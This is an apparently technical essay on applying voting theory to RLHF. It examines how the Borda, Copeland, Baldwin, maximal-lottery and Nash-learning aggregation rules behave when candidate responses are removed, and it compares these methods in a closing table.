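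Borda's and Copeland's rules treat all annotators equally but violate Arrow's independence condition. Mishra therefore overstates Arrow's theorem when he concludes from it that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model with RLHF while treating all annotators equally. His stronger claim, that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone's values, rests mainly on a theorem of Sen's. It shows that no rule can respect every unanimous preference if at least two people each have the final say on some private matter. Sen's theorem doesn't use an independence condition, so it isn't relevant to removals.

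Mishra also recommends that developers publish their voting rule with the model, so auditors would not have to infer it. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* argues that the right axioms depend on the context. On that view, the impossibility results leave developers with a practical choice about which removals their rule must withstand.

The limit also doesn't apply to some kinds of preference. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal on either side. With an odd number of annotators, the majority preferences always form a ranking, even after responses are removed. The colours have this structure when arranged in the order G, R, B. Majority voting is therefore stable on them, but the Borda winner still changes when G is removed.

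### Rules that keep a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner remains one when the developer removes other responses, so any rule that always picks it will keep it.

Xiao and colleagues get such a rule by changing the reward-model loss to use one majority label per pair, which gives Copeland's rule. They prove that if every annotator supplies a complete ranking, the result satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality and puts any Condorcet winner first. Pareto optimality holds because if everyone prefers X to Y, any majority that prefers Y to a third response also prefers X to it. X therefore wins every pair that Y wins, as well as the pair between them.

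Training on majority labels requires a penalty on large rewards whenever there is a Condorcet winner. It differs from standard training only if pairs have several votes each, and a single changed vote can reverse a label when the majority is narrow.

Without a Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule can still change its winner after a removal. The following five responses show how.

| Response | Beats | Wins | Wins after removing b and c |
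|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | 3 | 1 |
| b | c, e | 2 | removed |
| c | e | 1 | removed |
| d | b, c | 2 | 0 |
| e | a, d | 2 | 2 |

Response a wins with three victories. Fitting rewards to the ten majority labels gives a about 0.91, b, d and e 0, and c about −0.91. Removing b and c takes away two of a's victories and both of e's defeats, so e wins. Removing only b or only c leaves a and e tied.

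These majorities can arise even when every annotator's preferences are consistent. Twenty annotators, each with a complete ranking, can produce all ten majorities by 11 votes to 9.

*Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (Maskin, 2022) describes several other rules that always pick a Condorcet winner when one exists. One of them, Baldwin's method, works with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It drops the response with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until one remains. It never drops a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner's average win rate against the other remaining responses is above one half, while the mean of this rate across all remaining responses is exactly one half.

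In the colour example, the developer would fit the rewards, drop G, refit and get B. This assumes that each response has its own reward and that all pairs appear equally often. The procedure also produces only an order of elimination, which the developer must turn into new training labels before a reward model can score unseen text.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

An aggregation method can give each response a probability instead of naming one winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the maximal lottery, the solution to a two-player game. Each player chooses a probability distribution over the responses and draws one response from it. A player's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no opponent can beat on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery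 gives it all the probability.

When three responses form a cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates rank four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. A and C each beat D by 80, while D beats B by 10. The first row below shows the paper's result, and the other rows show the results of the same method after each possible removal.

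| Removed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| D | 17% | 17% | 67% | removed |
| A | removed | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 0% | removed | 100% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 0% | removed | 0% |

Removing D changes nothing because it had no probability. The original lottery is still available, and it already held its own against every distribution over all four proposals, including those that never use D. It therefore still holds its own when D is gone. The same argument applies to any removal of responses with zero probability, including several at once. (If some pairs are exactly tied, there may be several maximal lotteries, and a removal can add more.)

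Removing A has a different effect. A had a probability of only 17%, but its presence kept B's probability low. Without A, the majorities form a new cycle among B, C and D, and the odds of C against B fall from 4:1 to 1:8.

The earlier example with five responses shows the same division. If all the majorities are the same size, the lottery gives a, b and e a third of the probability each, and c and d none. Removing c and d leaves these probabilities unchanged, but removing b and c gives e all the probability. The lottery is therefore no more stable than Copeland's rule under that second removal, although it had given a only a third of the probability beforehand.

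Nash learning from human feedback applies this game to whole policies. The goal is to find the policy whose responses have the highest worst-case chance of being preferred over those of any other policy. For one prompt with a short list of responses, a developer can calculate the answer with a linear program. Halpern and colleagues explain that for open-ended text, training approaches the answer through self-play.

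This requires a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, instead of a reward model that scores one response at a time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that forcing indifferent annotators to choose doesn't change the result, provided they pick each response half the time. Annotators may favour the response they see first, so developers should randomise the order.

### How a KL penalty weakens the guarantee

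In practice, Nash learning also uses a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. The solution for one prompt then satisfies

new probability of X = base probability of X × exp(β × win rate of X against the new policy) / total,

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. This has the same form as the RLHF policy formula, with a win rate in place of the reward. (The two β values aren't comparable, because win rates and rewards have different scales.) Every response that the base model can write now keeps some probability, so the guarantee about removing responses with zero probability no longer applies.

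The table shows the solutions for the colours, starting from a base model that is equally likely to give any available colour.

| β | With G | With G removed and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R 37%, B 36%, G 27% | R 48%, B 52% |
| 10 | R 31%, B 64%, G 5% | R 27%, B 73% |

At β = 1, removing G changes the most likely colour from R to B, as it does under standard RLHF. The penalty keeps G common enough for R's unanimous wins over it to matter. B leads both with and without G only once G's probability falls below 20%, which requires β above about 2.3. An auditor should therefore test a Nash-trained policy at the β the developer uses.

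Halpern and colleagues report that, even with the penalty, Nash learning still loses as little average benefit as possible in the worst case, compared with policies that stay at least as close to the base model.

### Whether lotteries satisfy IIA

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and cite their colour-word experiment, in which the self-play policy kept answering "blue" whether or not green was an option. But blue was the Condorcet winner, so Copeland's rule would have passed the same test. The cycle in their third experiment is a harder test. Each colour in it gets a third of the probability, but removing any one gives all the probability to whichever of the other two the majority prefers.

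Whether this violates IIA depends on how IIA is defined. Brandl and Brandt's version requires that, for any set of alternatives, the group's preferences between lotteries over that set depend only on individuals' preferences between those same lotteries. Maximal lotteries come from a rule that meets this condition. In the budget example, the group prefers B to C by 10 votes whatever anyone thinks of A.

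The condition doesn't require B and C to keep the same odds in the group's favourite lottery. That requirement would be a version of Luce's condition, which maximal lotteries violate, as removing A shows.

Maximal lotteries also satisfy contraction consistency, which requires that the chosen lottery still be chosen after a removal if it is still available. If the developer removes a response that had positive probability, the lottery is no longer available, and the condition does not restrict what replaces it. The condition therefore protects against fewer removals than the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" might suggest.

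Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only way to satisfy Pareto optimality and their version of IIA while treating everyone equally, if people can rank the alternatives in any order. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because they don't require the group's preferences to form a ranking. Their theorem also assumes that each person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better result, regardless of how much better it is.

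That assumption is questionable for language models. Suppose a user ranks a brilliant answer first, an adequate one second and a dangerous one third. Under the assumption, the user must prefer a policy that gives the brilliant answer 51% of the time and the dangerous one 49% of the time to a policy that always gives the adequate one. A developer who uses maximal lotteries should therefore exclude unacceptable responses separately instead of relying on votes to exclude them.

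### Maskin's defence of the Borda count

Maskin's argument that a rule should reflect strength of preference rests on an example structured like the colours one. In it, 45% of voters rank x over z over y, and 55% rank y over x over z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x gets 245 points per 100 voters and y gets 210. If the first group moves z to last place, y wins by 255 to 245. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this kind of reversal as a failure of RLHF, but Maskin considers it desirable.

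He accepts that Arrow's condition has a good purpose, to stop a third candidate from splitting the vote. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, Trump has the most first choices because Rubio takes first-choice votes that would otherwise go to Kasich. The Borda count elects Kasich whether or not Rubio runs.

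Maskin's weaker condition lets the collective order of X and Y change only if some voter reorders the two or ranks a different number of candidates between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because each voter adds one point to the lead of whichever of the two they prefer, plus one for every candidate they rank in between. In the published version of his paper, Maskin describes this relaxation as exactly what is needed to account for strength of preference.

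The weaker condition still rules out vote-splitting as Maskin defines it. He treats an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. Moving Rubio from last place to first on some ballots never puts him between Kasich and Trump, so it cannot change their order. But removing G moves it to last place for the two annotators who had ranked it between R and B, so the condition allows the winner to change.

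A majority cycle helps to show why only the Borda count satisfies this condition and Maskin's other axioms, which include equal treatment of voters and of candidates. Suppose three voters rank X over Y over Z, Y over Z over X, and Z over X over Y. If the collective ranking put X above Y, equal treatment would also require Y above Z and Z above X, which is impossible, so all three must tie. Two voters rank X directly above Y, and one ranks Y above X with Z in between. For X and Y to tie, that one voter's preference must count twice as much as each of the other two. The weaker condition extends this two-to-one weighting to other sets of rankings.

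Maskin also describes a case in which a gap does indicate a stronger preference. Suppose each voter's utilities for the three candidates are independent random draws from the same distribution. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected difference in utility is 0.5 between a voter's first and third choices, but only 0.25 between adjacent choices. In the colour example, the two annotators who prefer R to B would gain an expected total of 1 if R won instead of B, while the other three would gain an expected total of 0.75 if B won instead of R. R would then be the better choice on average, and removing G would discard useful information.

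### Replies to Maskin

The assumption of independent draws is hard to defend when responses are near-duplicates. If G is a paraphrase of R, every annotator will value the two about equally. An annotator who ranks G between R and B has then noticed only a small difference between the paraphrases, which is almost no evidence of how much they prefer R to B. Without a reason to think that the two annotators care more than the other three, B's three votes should win. Maskin's defence is therefore more convincing when the third response is a substantially different answer.

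Accepting Maskin's weaker version of independence doesn't by itself commit a developer to the Borda count. According to Maskin, Gendler constructed a different rule that satisfies all the conditions except ranking consistency. This condition requires that if several groups voting separately would produce the same strict ranking, the top candidate in that ranking must also come first when the groups vote together.

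*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens Arrow's condition in a different way. Together with five other axioms, this weaker condition singles out a method for deciding when one candidate defeats another. People who agree that Arrow's condition is too strict can therefore still disagree about what should replace it.

Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, each with no individual weight. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number of voters and adds an axiom that prevents small changes in voters' preferences from having too large an effect. The finite case matters for reward models because a prompt may have only a few annotators.

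Another objection to the Borda count, Halpern and colleagues explain, is that it rewards broad acceptability, which critics think gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. In the colour example, R is everybody's first or second choice, while B is first for three annotators and last for two. Some developers might prefer R because it is broadly acceptable, even if they don't believe that G provides any evidence about strength of preference.

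If strength of preference matters, a developer can also try to measure it directly. Halpern and colleagues mention using response times or asking each annotator for more than one comparison. Annotators could also grade each response separately, but Maskin doubts that anyone can verify such grades and warns that voters have more incentive to exaggerate them than to misreport a ranking. Exaggeration is less of a worry in paid annotation than in an election, because an annotator usually has less at stake in the result than a voter does.

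Separate grades also make removals easier to handle. Suppose annotators mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and the developer counts the approvals. Removing a response after annotation leaves the other totals unchanged. If all five annotators approve their top two colours, R gets five approvals, B three and G two. If they approve only their first choice, B gets three, R two and G none. The winner depends on how strict the annotators are, but removing G doesn't change the winner in either case.

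### Choosing a method

A developer who accepts Maskin's argument should keep comparisons with a response that has been ruled out, even if the policy will never be allowed to write it. The developer can do this by choosing a fixed panel of responses and scoring every candidate by its average win rate against the panel. Ruling out one candidate then cannot change any other candidate's score. With all three colours on the panel, R stays ahead of B after the developer rules out G. The disadvantages are that R wins even though three of the five annotators prefer B to R, and that a different panel could produce a different winner.

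If the priority is to respect head-to-head majorities, a rule that keeps Condorcet winners is a better choice. Copeland's rule requires the fewest changes to standard training, but is worth using only if the developer can collect enough votes per pair to identify the majorities reliably. Nash learning is more suitable when cycles are common and varied answers are acceptable, but it takes more computing. Scoring eight sampled answers with a reward model takes eight evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 28.

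The guarantees below assume that the developer knows the true vote shares and, where a method uses rewards, fits a separate reward for each response. The last column counts the extra work and is not based on measured training times.

| Method | Removals it withstands | Information it needs | Cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry (Borda) | Those that take away less than the winner's lead over each rival | Individual votes, with pairs sampled evenly | One score per answer |
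| Xiao and colleagues' loss (Copeland) | Any removal of other responses, if the winner is a Condorcet winner | Several votes on every pair | Same as standard training, plus the extra labels |
| Baldwin's method | Any removal of other responses, if the winner is a Condorcet winner | Vote shares for every pair | Repeated fits, then training on the final order |
| Maximal lottery, or Nash learning without a KL penalty | Any removal of responses with zero probability | Vote shares for every pair, or a model that predicts them | Comparisons between sampled answers |
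| Nash learning with a KL penalty | No general guarantee, so test at the β in use | The same, plus the base model's probabilities | Comparisons between sampled answers, plus the penalty |
| Win rate against a fixed panel | Any removal that leaves the panel unchanged | Votes on each response against every panel member | One comparison per panel member for each answer |
| Separate grades or approvals | Any removal of other responses after annotation | A grade for every response, on a scale that annotators use alike | One score per answer, plus the cost of collecting grades |
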